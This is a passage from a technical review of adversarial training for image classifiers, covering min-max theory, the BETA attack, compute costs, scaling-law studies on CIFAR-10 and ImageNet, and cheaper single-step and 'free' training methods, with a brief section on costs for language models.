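For example, suppose the defender chooses a number θ, the attacker chooses δ = −1 or δ = 1, and the loss is (θ − δ)². The min-max solution is θ = 0, where the worst-case loss is 1. It isn't part of an equilibrium, because if the attacker settled on δ = 1, the defender would move to θ = 1, and the attacker would then switch to −1. If the players take turns making the best reply to each other's last move, θ jumps between −1 and 1 forever, and the worst-case loss is 4 at both values. If the defender instead takes small gradient steps and the attacker replies after each one, θ stays near 0. An equilibrium does exist if the attacker can choose at random, picking −1 and 1 with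 equal probability.

The min-max objective is still reasonable for security without an equilibrium, since a white-box attacker moves last anyway. But without one, we can't assume that training will converge just because both players keep improving.

General theory also gives little reason to expect that training solves the min-max problem. Cevher quotes a 2020 result that deciding whether an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard, even for smooth functions. That result concerns the hardest cases, and the problems in training image classifiers may be easier.

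### A game in which training never settles

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting simple enough to work out exactly. A linear classifier with weights w predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1, from features x that are independent given the label. Feature i has mean yμ_i. The loss is max(0, 1 − y w · x) plus a penalty on large weights. The attacker may change each feature by at most ε.

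A feature with average μ_i is non-robust if |μ_i| is no larger than ε, because the attacker can then move that average to zero or beyond. Balcan and colleagues modelled adversarial training as alternating best responses. The attacker finds the worst perturbation of every point for the current classifier, then the defender trains a new classifier to the optimum on the perturbed data, and the two steps repeat.

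Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, and ε is 0.02. If the classifier gives this feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the positive class down to −0.01 and the negative class up to 0.01. The feature's average is now higher in the negative class, so the defender's best response is a negative weight. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the positive class up to 0.03, and the defender's best response is a positive weight again.

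Balcan and colleagues proved that a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next. If there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the classifier always puts a substantial share of its weight on them and never converges.

The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight. In equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature just enough to bring its average to zero in both classes, rather than as far as allowed. The feature then carries no useful signal, so the defender has no reason to use it. Balcan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier proof that no equilibrium exists when both players are deterministic. That proof assumed an attacker who leaves an image alone if the attack would not change the prediction, whereas in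 standard adversarial training the attacker raises the loss regardless.

For a linear classifier, one can write down the worst perturbation as a formula in w, put it into the loss, and minimise the result directly. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training, and proved that it also gives non-robust features no weight. They compared it with alternating training in two experiments:

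- The first used artificial data with one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak, non-robust ones. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered points and 0% robust accuracy. The direct method reached 70% on both, which is what the robust feature alone can give.
- The second used a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, at a radius of 64/255. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% for the direct method and 20% for alternating training. The weights also changed almost three times as much per round under alternating training.

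In the second experiment, the defender took five gradient steps between attacks. When Balcan and colleagues reduced this to one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. With two steps, alternating training lost about 10 percentage points, and with three it lost almost 20.

Balcan and colleagues were surprised that the two methods match when the defender takes one step per attack, but this follows from Danskin's theorem. For a linear classifier with no zero weights, the gradient of the direct objective equals the gradient at the worst-case perturbation, so one step of either method is the same. The methods differ only when the defender keeps training against an outdated attack. PGD training of deep networks normally takes one weight step per attack, and the learning rate keeps that step small. The proof of non-convergence therefore applies to a much more extreme procedure than the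 one people use. Balcan and colleagues partly concede this when they note that real training doesn't find each player's optimum.

### Does the attacker maximise the right loss?

Even an exact solution of the min-max problem would optimize cross-entropy, while robust accuracy depends on the number of mistakes. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that replacing the number of mistakes with cross-entropy is safe when the defender minimizes it but unsafe when the attacker maximizes it.

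Maximizing cross-entropy can fail to find an input that the network misclassifies, even when one exists. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Lowering this bound limits the error, but raising it need not raise the error. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Its loss is 2.21, but its prediction is still right. If it instead gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, its loss is only 0.71, but its prediction is wrong. An attacker who wants the highest cross-entropy would choose the first outcome.

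Robey and colleagues also constructed a full classifier in which this happens. It takes two inputs and gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The point is (0, −1), its correct class is the first, and the attacker may move it a distance of up to 0.8:

| Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 0) | 0.55 | 1 (correct) |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | 1 (correct) |
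| (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | 3 (wrong) |

The second row has the highest cross-entropy of any allowed perturbation, so an attacker who solves the inner problem perfectly misses the adversarial example in the third row. This can happen only with three or more classes. With two, cross-entropy depends only on the gap between the two scores, so maximizing the loss causes a mistake whenever an allowed perturbation can.

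An image whose true maximum loss is below log 2 is safe, whichever perturbation reaches that maximum. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that standard adversarial training voids all guarantees on robustness. The guarantee doesn't help when the average worst-case loss is above log 2, because the bound on robust error is then over 100%. In that range, the attacker's choice of perturbation matters, and maximizing cross-entropy can lead to the wrong one.

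### Two objectives and the BETA algorithm

The proposed fix gives the players different objectives. The defender still minimises cross-entropy. For every wrong class j, the attacker looks at the difference

M_j = (score of class j) − (score of the correct class)

and searches for the perturbation and the class that make it largest. If the largest difference is positive, the perturbation is an adversarial example. If it is negative, none exists. This is equivalent to maximising the error itself, but gradients can be used on it. Because one player's loss is no longer the other's gain, the game is not zero-sum.

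The algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate gradient attack towards each wrong class, projecting back onto the perturbation set after every step, and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. The network then trains on that perturbation with the usual loss. The equivalence holds only for exact maxima, which BETA, like PGD, may miss in a deep network.

On CIFAR-10 there are nine wrong classes, so ten steps of BETA need about 90 input gradients per image, compared with ten for PGD. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their training method takes much more compute than PGD training or TRADES. They trained a medium-sized residual network, ResNet-18, at a radius of 8/255 and compared the checkpoint with the best validation performance with the last one. APGD is AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD:

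| Training method | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

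At their best checkpoints, ten-step BETA is about as robust as ten-step PGD and has 1.7 points more clean accuracy, but it needs roughly nine times as many attack gradients. Twenty-step BETA is more robust under both attacks, but takes twice as much compute as ten-step BETA.

The difference is much larger at the end of training. Under PGD-40, the PGD-trained network lost 6.5 points between its best and last checkpoints, while the network trained with ten-step BETA lost 0.2. In the learning curves, robust test accuracy fell after the first learning rate cut with PGD training but held steady with BETA. Robey and colleagues infer that the wrong attacker objective causes robust overfitting.

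The experiment supports the claim that BETA reduced robust overfitting in this setting, but the reason is less certain. BETA changes both the attacker's objective and how much the attacker searches, and the paper tests one type of network on one dataset. If the objective were the whole cause, robust overfitting should also disappear in problems with two classes, where cross-entropy and the score difference favour the same perturbations. The experiments all use ten classes, so they don't test this prediction. Another possible explanation for robust overfitting is a growing imbalance between the attacker and the defender during training.

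The last PGD-trained checkpoint scored 39.45% under PGD-40 but, oddly, 42.62% under APGD, which is usually the stronger attack. PGD training lost 1.7 points to overfitting when measured with APGD, compared with 6.5 points with PGD-40. BETA still lost less under APGD, but its advantage was smaller.

BETA did well as an attack on trained networks. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models then available, model accuracy under 30 steps of BETA was within 0.17 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, and BETA ran about five times as fast. AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD, also limited to 30 steps, did as well or very slightly better on all nine. These results support attacking each wrong class separately, although existing attacks already did that.

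### What the training results show

The usual reply to these objections is that adversarial training works. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 when they cut the learning rate. They took this as evidence that they were solving the min-max problem reliably, even though the theorem's assumptions didn't hold.

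A falling loss doesn't by itself show that training solves the min-max problem, because the loss is measured with the same attack that the network trains against. FGSM training also lowers its own loss, without making the network robust to PGD. Stronger evidence comes from Mądry and colleagues' released CIFAR-10 network, which was almost as accurate against AutoAttack, an attack not used in its training, as against PGD. PGD training must therefore have removed many real adversarial examples.

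This shows that the procedure makes progress on the min-max problem, but it doesn't show that it finds the best solution. It is hard to say how much better a network could do, but attempts to repair the theory give a rough idea. DDi did worse than PGD on the usual kind of network, and twenty-step BETA beat ten-step PGD by less than 1 point under APGD when both kept their best checkpoints. So far, correcting the direction of the update or the attacker's objective has added little robustness at the best point of a run. Robust overfitting causes larger losses of robustness later in training.

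## Why does adversarial training cost several times as much, and what does more compute buy?

Counting passes through the network gives a good estimate of how much compute the attack adds to training, and how that amount grows as the attack takes more steps. More compute improves robustness, but how much depends on how researchers use it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adding new training images has usually helped more than training a larger network on the same images.

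### Counting one training step

A forward pass, which turns a batch of images into class scores, is a convenient unit of compute. Most of its compute goes into multiplying each layer's input by the layer's weights. The backward pass does two multiplications of about that size in each layer. One computes the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which is needed to continue back towards the image, and the other computes the gradient with respect to the layer's weights. A full backward pass therefore takes about 2 units, and an ordinary training step, which does one forward and one backward pass, takes about 3.

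An attack step needs the gradient with respect to the pixels but not the weights. If the code skips the weight gradients, the step costs about 2 units. If the code computes them anyway and throws them away, it costs 3. The weight update after the attack costs another 3. Training with K-step PGD therefore costs between (2K + 3)/3 and K + 1 times as much as ordinary training:

| Attack steps (K) | Units, skipping weight gradients | Times ordinary training | Units, computing them | Times ordinary training |
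|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 7 | 17 | 5.7 | 24 | 8 |
| 10 | 23 | 7.7 | 33 | 11 |
| 40 | 83 | 27.7 | 123 | 41 |

Mądry and colleagues used 7 attack steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. The ten-step BETA attack computes 90 input gradients per image, so by the same count, a training step that uses it takes about 61 times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Measured times agree with these estimates. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) timed the training of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training took 780 minutes (13 hours), and training with seven-step PGD took 5,418 minutes (about 90 hours). The ratio is 6.9, within the predicted range of 5.7 to 8.

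In their CIFAR-100 runs, ordinary training took 811 minutes, two-step PGD training 2,053 and seven-step PGD training 5,157. The five extra steps added 3,104 minutes, or about 621 each, which is 77% of an ordinary run. Adding two steps at that rate to the ordinary run gives 2,053 minutes, which matches the two-step run, so training time grows linearly with the number of attack steps, K. If ordinary training counts as 3 units, each attack step adds about 2.3, which is between the 2 and 3 units of the count.

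The five extra steps raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 17.08% to 22.76%, but they also lowered clean accuracy from 67.94% to 59.87% and made training slower.

### Why ten-step TRADES costs nine times as much

TRADES compares the network's output on an unaltered image with its output on the attacked one, so it has to process both. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured one training step with a ten-step attack at 27 forward passes, against about 3 for an ordinary step. The 27 units break down as follows:

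- 1 for a forward pass on the unaltered images, which gives the output that the attack tries to move away from
- 20 for ten attack steps, at 2 units each
- 2 for the forward passes that the loss needs, on the unaltered images and the attacked ones
- 4 for a full backward pass through both sets of images

Plain PGD training with ten steps needs 23 units, so TRADES needs about 17% more. Reusing the output from the first forward pass would save one unit.

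The extra compute that TRADES needs becomes a smaller share of the total as the attack takes more steps. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that TRADES increased the compute per epoch by 30% with one attack step and by 8% with ten. They assumed that every backward pass takes 2 units of compute, which makes the attack's share of the total larger and TRADES's extra share smaller.

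### Larger networks, longer runs and bigger images

Network size and training length also multiply the compute, on top of the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues trained wide residual networks with 36 million to 266 million weights, and one forward pass through the largest takes 7.4 times as many operations as one through the smallest. They trained some networks for 100 epochs and others for 400, which takes four times as much compute. Ten-step TRADES multiplies compute by another nine, so the largest recipe takes about 270 times as much as 100 epochs of ordinary training on the smallest network. One such run would take more than 16 days on four V100 graphics processors. The 400-epoch recipe also keeps a running average of the weights, which adds little arithmetic but doubles the memory for weights.

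Adversarial training takes far more compute on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images, and researchers usually train on them at 224 by 224 pixels, which is 49 times as many pixels as in a CIFAR-10 image. A convolutional network's work grows with the number of pixels, so one epoch would take more than a thousand times as much compute. Shafahi and colleagues noted that one group had used 128 V100s for adversarial training on ImageNet and another had used 53 P100s, an older GPU model. Few organisations could afford that in 2019, which prompted work on cheaper methods.

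Later ImageNet recipes use shorter attacks, usually of two or three steps, but train for many epochs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares four robust ImageNet classifiers and reports that three of them trained for 300 epochs. A three-step attack makes each of those epochs take three to four times as much compute as a standard one.

### What 320 training runs found

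Debenedetti and colleagues asked how much robustness such spending buys. They trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, using four network sizes, two losses (Mądry's and TRADES), two kinds of unit, five attack lengths from 1 to 10 steps, two schedules, and either no extra data or a million synthetic images. The total compute per run varied by a factor of about 100. They divided this range into 19 bins, took the model with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a curve:

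accuracy = C × (compute)^α

The best fit had α = 0.01, so multiplying compute by ten multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A model at 60% accuracy would reach only 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

Taken literally, the curve implies that going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much compute. That figure is extremely sensitive to the exponent, which is very small and has only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015 would lower the figure to about 30,000 times. The best published model had already reached 71% when the study came out, while the best of the 320 reached 60.14%.

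The study's models were weaker than expected. Debenedetti and colleagues trained one with a published recipe reported to reach 63.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, but it reached only 59.92%, and checking the code and settings did not close the gap. They suggest that the strongest recipes may depend on small details of the training setup. They also ran each setting only once, so some differences between models could be due to chance.

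The study's design also limits the conclusion. Much of the extra compute went into longer attacks, larger networks and more passes over the same images, and no run used more than a million synthetic images. The exponent describes the gains from using compute in those ways, and is little evidence of what would happen if compute also went into training on much more data. The results give some support for this caution, since the strongest predictors of robustness were synthetic data, the choice of loss and the size of the network, and size mattered more when synthetic data was available.

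### Scaling the model and the data together

To test the effect of data, Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Each run used ten-step TRADES and showed the network almost every image only once, so a longer run always meant more data. The images came from seven versions of image generators of differing quality.

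They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a separate network extracts from generated and real images. Lower is better, and zero means the statistics match. Their generators' scores ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

One of their formulas predicts the loss under attack, L, from the number of weights N and the number of training images D:

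L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that remains with an infinite network and infinite data. For perfect synthetic images, the fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Lower quality changes B and raises E, to about 0.56 for the best generator. The team also found that a straight line converts loss into accuracy well:

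accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

Their most robust model, the top CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million mostly synthetic images, counting repeats. With the constants for the best generator, the formula gives a loss of 0.06 from the size of the network, 0.08 from the amount of data, and 0.56 that would remain however much both increased. The total, about 0.70, corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%. The trained model reached 73.71% under AutoAttack. The formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is typically about a point higher than under AutoAttack, so the agreement is good but not exact.

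The run took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly 30 times as many as the largest run in the earlier study. Extrapolating Debenedetti's curve to that budget gives about 62%. The actual result differs partly because the earlier study used weaker models, but the extra images are the most obvious change.

Even so, accuracy rises slowly with compute. Under the formula, the best way to use more compute is to grow the network and the dataset at nearly the same rate, so ten times the compute would allow a network about 3 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. This would cut the removable part of the record model's loss by about a quarter and raise its accuracy by about 2.4 points, to roughly 76%.

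Using the same compute better also helped. The previous best model had 267 million weights and scored 70.69%. According to the formulas, it was too large for its training compute and had seen too little data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59%. A smaller network also takes less compute to run after training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the best size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss.

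### How firm is the 90% limit?

With perfect synthetic images and unlimited compute, the formula gives a loss of 0.48 and an accuracy of about 90%, the plateau that Bartoldson and colleagues emphasise. With images from their best generator, it gives a plateau of about 84%, so better images would raise the limit.

The estimated plateau also depends on which formula is fitted. Another formula in the study, which allows for poor data causing overfitting sooner, predicts a loss of 0.52 with perfect images, implying a limit of about 87% accuracy. Both limits extrapolate well beyond the roughly 74% that the study's best model reached under AutoAttack, and both assume that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy holds that far.

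Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy, which they put at 90.46%, would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. With their published constants, the formula gives about 89% at that budget and never quite reaches 90.46%, so the estimate is for coming close to human accuracy. Even that would require training a network with trillions of weights on tens of trillions of distinct images.

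The exact number therefore means little, but the conclusion that scale alone won't close the gap is safer. By the same formula, reaching even 80% with the best available generator would take thousands of times the compute of the record run. This conclusion holds only for the method tested, because all the runs used one family of networks, one dataset and a ten-step attack. A more efficient algorithm or a different kind of network could change the constants.

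### When the attack changes the right answer

Researchers choose the perturbation radius so that an attacked image should keep its correct label, but few had checked whether this holds for attacks on very robust networks. To fool such a network, an attack may also have to change the features that people use to recognize the image.

Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 model sorted the attacked versions into the ten classes and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. The three people then did the same with the unaltered versions. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images, and at least 21% lower for each person.

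An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. About 39% of the invalid images were deceptive, meaning that the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, one horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object.

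The human accuracy of 90.46% is partly assumed. On average, the three people classified about 1,675 of the 2,629 images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 test images right, because the model had. GPT-4 classified 1,160 of the 2,629 correctly, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

These figures don't measure how robust people are to attack. The attack was aimed at the network, and one designed for a particular person might do more damage. The assumption about the other 7,371 images raises the estimate, while the small, blurry images lower it, since the people also misclassified some of the unaltered versions. Three colleagues who already knew the dataset are too few to determine the figure to within a few points. Their 90.46% is close to the formula's plateau of 90%, which is suggestive but may be partly luck.

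The evidence that invalid images exist is stronger than the evidence for how many there are. A viewer can see that the horse now looks like a dog, and an earlier study found that attacks on robust networks could also fool people on larger ImageNet photographs. A benchmark that counts "dog" as a mistake on such an image lowers the network's score for giving the answer people would give.

Removing the 727 invalid images raises the best model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. This correction can only help the model, because the team examined only images the model had got wrong. A gap of 17 points remains, so invalid images explain a good part of the remaining error but not most of it.

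They may affect training as well. When the team ran the weaker, ten-step training attack on the same horse, the resulting image looked partway between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would teach the network to classify that image as a horse with full confidence. The team did not measure how often this happens.

### More data and compute on ImageNet

The largest experiment on ImageNet had more encouraging results. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, at a radius of 4/255. To reduce the compute needed, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a short attack, then finished briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack.

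They added images from ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled collection of about 13 million, and from two sets of captioned web images, LAION-400M and DataComp-1B. The captions took the place of class labels. In the table, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are networks of increasing size, and compute is relative to the first row:

| Network | Added data | Images seen, with repeats | Compute | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
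|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | none | 0.3 billion | 1 | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L | none | 0.3 billion | 3 | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H | none | 0.3 billion | 11 | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 0.3 billion | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 0.8 billion | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 0.8 billion | 13 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.6 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
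| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.2 billion | 53 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute and slightly lowered robustness. With ImageNet-21K added, ViT-H reached 60.5% robustness using only a little more compute than on ImageNet alone. Using more varied data also raised ViT-L's robustness by 1.1 points for the same number of images seen. Longer training on ImageNet alone gave diminishing returns.

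From the first row to the last, 53 times the compute raised robust accuracy by 15.2 points. That is a relative gain of about 16% for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with 2% in Debenedetti's fit. The difference shows that a single exponent for compute can mislead if it leaves out how the compute was used. It doesn't show that ImageNet is easier to scale, because the two figures come from different datasets and attacks, and Wang and colleagues changed the data and the network along with the compute budget.

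Wang and colleagues' largest model had a billion weights and took about 15 times the compute of the previous best. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from 59.6%, with 83.9% clean accuracy. It also resisted attacks it had not trained against, with 70.4% accuracy under an ℓ2 limit, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. They estimate that the same run with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

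### The best results as of 2026

Bunzel surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026 and found that its newest model dated from 2024. The table combines that survey with the results above. All the robust accuracies are under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and limit | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | best on leaderboard | 95.51% | 87.28% |
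| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | best on leaderboard | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | best on leaderboard | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The three leaderboard entries all use MeanSparse, which takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal features. The CIFAR-10 model that lost about 2 points under an adapted attack also uses it, so these three figures may also be somewhat too high. On ImageNet, the model from Wang and colleagues scores well above the leaderboard's best entry, but it was trained on far more data. Of the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet models, 29 trained only on the standard training set.

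More compute and data have reduced the loss of clean accuracy but not eliminated it. The ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%. Robust models still lose an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

### How the cost changes for language models

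A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can't move a token a small distance along a gradient, because there are no intermediate values between tokens. Adversarial training can either search for harmful text or perturb the numbers that represent the text inside the model. These methods require very different amounts of compute.

A token search can use gradients to pick out promising replacements, but it has to test them with forward passes because gradients poorly predict the effect of swapping whole tokens. Testing 500 candidates in each of 500 rounds takes 250,000 forward passes for a single prompt, compared with the equivalent of 20 for a ten-step attack on an image. Even ten rounds would make a training step take well over a thousand times as much compute as usual. Training therefore has to use much shorter searches or reuse adversarial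 prompts from earlier steps.

Perturbing the model's internal representations avoids the token search. The model converts every token into a list of numbers, and PGD can change those numbers a little at a time, just as it changes pixels. As with images, a training step with ten attack steps then takes about 7.7 times as much compute as an ordinary one. Perturbing a layer halfway through the model reduces this to about 4.5 times, because the attack can run the lower half once and then rerun only the upper half. However, the altered numbers may not correspond to any text that a person could type. A model that resists them may still fail on real prompts, so developers still need token searches for testing.

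These multipliers apply to a much larger base in language models. Bartoldson and colleagues compare their runs with Llama 7B, which has 6.7 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens. The usual estimate for ordinary language-model training is 6 operations per weight per token, or about 4 × 10^22 operations in total for Llama 7B. Training their best CIFAR-10 classifier, which sorts tiny images into ten classes, took about one twenty-eighth as much compute. Using a ten-step attack on Llama's internal representations throughout training would raise its total to about 3 × 10^23 operations.

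Developers can avoid most of this extra compute by limiting adversarial training to a short final stage. If that stage is 1% of ordinary training, the ten-step attack adds about 7% to the total, while the ten-round token search would multiply the total by about 18. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examines another option, which is to use the compute when the model answers a prompt instead of during training.

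## Can the cost be cut without losing robustness?

The attack accounts for 20 of the 23 units of compute in each training step with ten-step PGD, so most attempts to reduce the compute used in adversarial training change the attack. The first methods that used less compute roughly matched the robustness that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. But PGD training has since become faster and more robust, and these methods compare less well with PGD training that has the same improvements.

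### Reusing the backward pass

A backward pass for the weights carries the gradient back through almost the whole network. Continuing through the first layer to the pixels adds little work, so one pass can provide both the weight gradient and the input gradient. Shafahi and colleagues built "free" adversarial training on this. It keeps a perturbation δ in memory and treats each batch as follows:

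1. Run one forward and one backward pass on x + δ, computing both ∇θ L and ∇x L.
2. Move the weights a short distance against ∇θ L.
3. Replace δ with δ + ε · sign(∇x L), then clip every value to between −ε and ε.
4. Go through lines 1 to 3 m times on the same batch, then start the next batch with the current δ.

Each pass gives only one attack step, so the method replays each batch m times. Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of weight updates the same. With m = 8, a 200-epoch schedule becomes 25 epochs with eight replays of each batch, and takes about as long as ordinary training.

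Unlike in PGD training, the weights change between attack steps, so each step follows a gradient from slightly older weights. A new batch also inherits a perturbation meant for different images. Neither seemed to do much harm on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
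| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With each batch replayed m = 8 times, free training was about 1 point more robust than PGD training and took a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, it led by 3 points. More replays lowered clean accuracy, partly because the network saw the whole dataset fewer times. A large m also lowered accuracy in ordinary training, without any attack.

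Free training had matched the 2017 network, but it did less well in later comparisons with PGD training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrained more than twenty methods with the same network and schedule. Free training reached 44.34% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about 6 points less than PGD training when both used weight averaging, which takes a running average of the weights as the final model.

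YOPO (You Only Propagate Once), another method from 2019, reduces the computation needed for a multi-step attack. The perturbation enters the network only through the first layer, so YOPO runs one full pass, holds the gradient at the first layer's output fixed, and takes several attack steps that recompute only that layer. The 5-3 version makes five full passes and takes three of these steps after each. Shafahi and colleagues compared its published result with free training, using the same wide network and batch size, and found almost the same accuracy under PGD-20, 47.98% for YOPO and 48.03% for free training.

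### One step from a random start

Free training and FGSM training both take full-size steps, but only free training produces networks that resist PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, suspected that this was because free training starts each attack from a non-zero perturbation. They tested this by giving FGSM a random start and clipping the result, which makes it single-step PGD.

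An epoch of single-step adversarial training from a random starting point takes about as much compute as two ordinary epochs. "Fast Is Better Than Free" reports its best results with a step size of 10/255 for a perturbation radius of 8/255. The step is slightly longer than the radius because a step from a random point often stops short of the edge of the allowed region.

Wong and colleagues also borrowed techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train networks quickly and cheaply. A cyclic learning rate rises and then falls within a short run, so training needs fewer epochs. Mixed-precision arithmetic does much of the computation with 16-bit numbers in place of 32-bit ones. Both techniques also work for PGD training and free training, which makes it possible to separate their effect from that of the cheaper attack:

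| Training method | DAWNBench techniques | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps (published 2017) | no | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |
| PGD, 7 steps | yes | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |
| Free, m = 8 (published 2019) | no | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Free, m = 8 | yes | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | yes | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | yes | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |

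The last run took about 1/400 of the time of the 2017 run. Most of the saving came with the DAWNBench techniques, as the time for PGD training fell 72-fold, from 4,966 minutes to 69. Switching from PGD to FGSM then reduced the time by a factor of 5.7. Counting passes would predict a factor of 3.4 to 4, so the PGD and FGSM runs probably also differed in length.

The 72-fold figure is rough, because the two published results come from different network architectures and weaker test attacks. Both tests used 20 steps of PGD, with no restarts for the 2017 network and ten for free training, whereas Wong and colleagues tested their own networks with 50 steps and ten restarts. The published networks would probably score a little lower under that stronger attack.

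In a fairer comparison, where all runs use the DAWNBench techniques, PGD training is 4.6 points more robust than the best FGSM run. Wong and colleagues' claim that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD therefore holds against the 2017 result but not against their own PGD run. Their method still made experiments much faster. It reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes, and 43% on ImageNet at a radius of 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for free training.

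### Catastrophic overfitting

The same experiments showed how easily single-step training fails. Without a random start, the FGSM run ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD, although an earlier checkpoint had 38.86%. A run with a random start and a step of 16/255 also ended at 0.00%, after reaching 40.38%. A step that long moves every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range, wherever it started, so the network trains only on the corners of the perturbation set.

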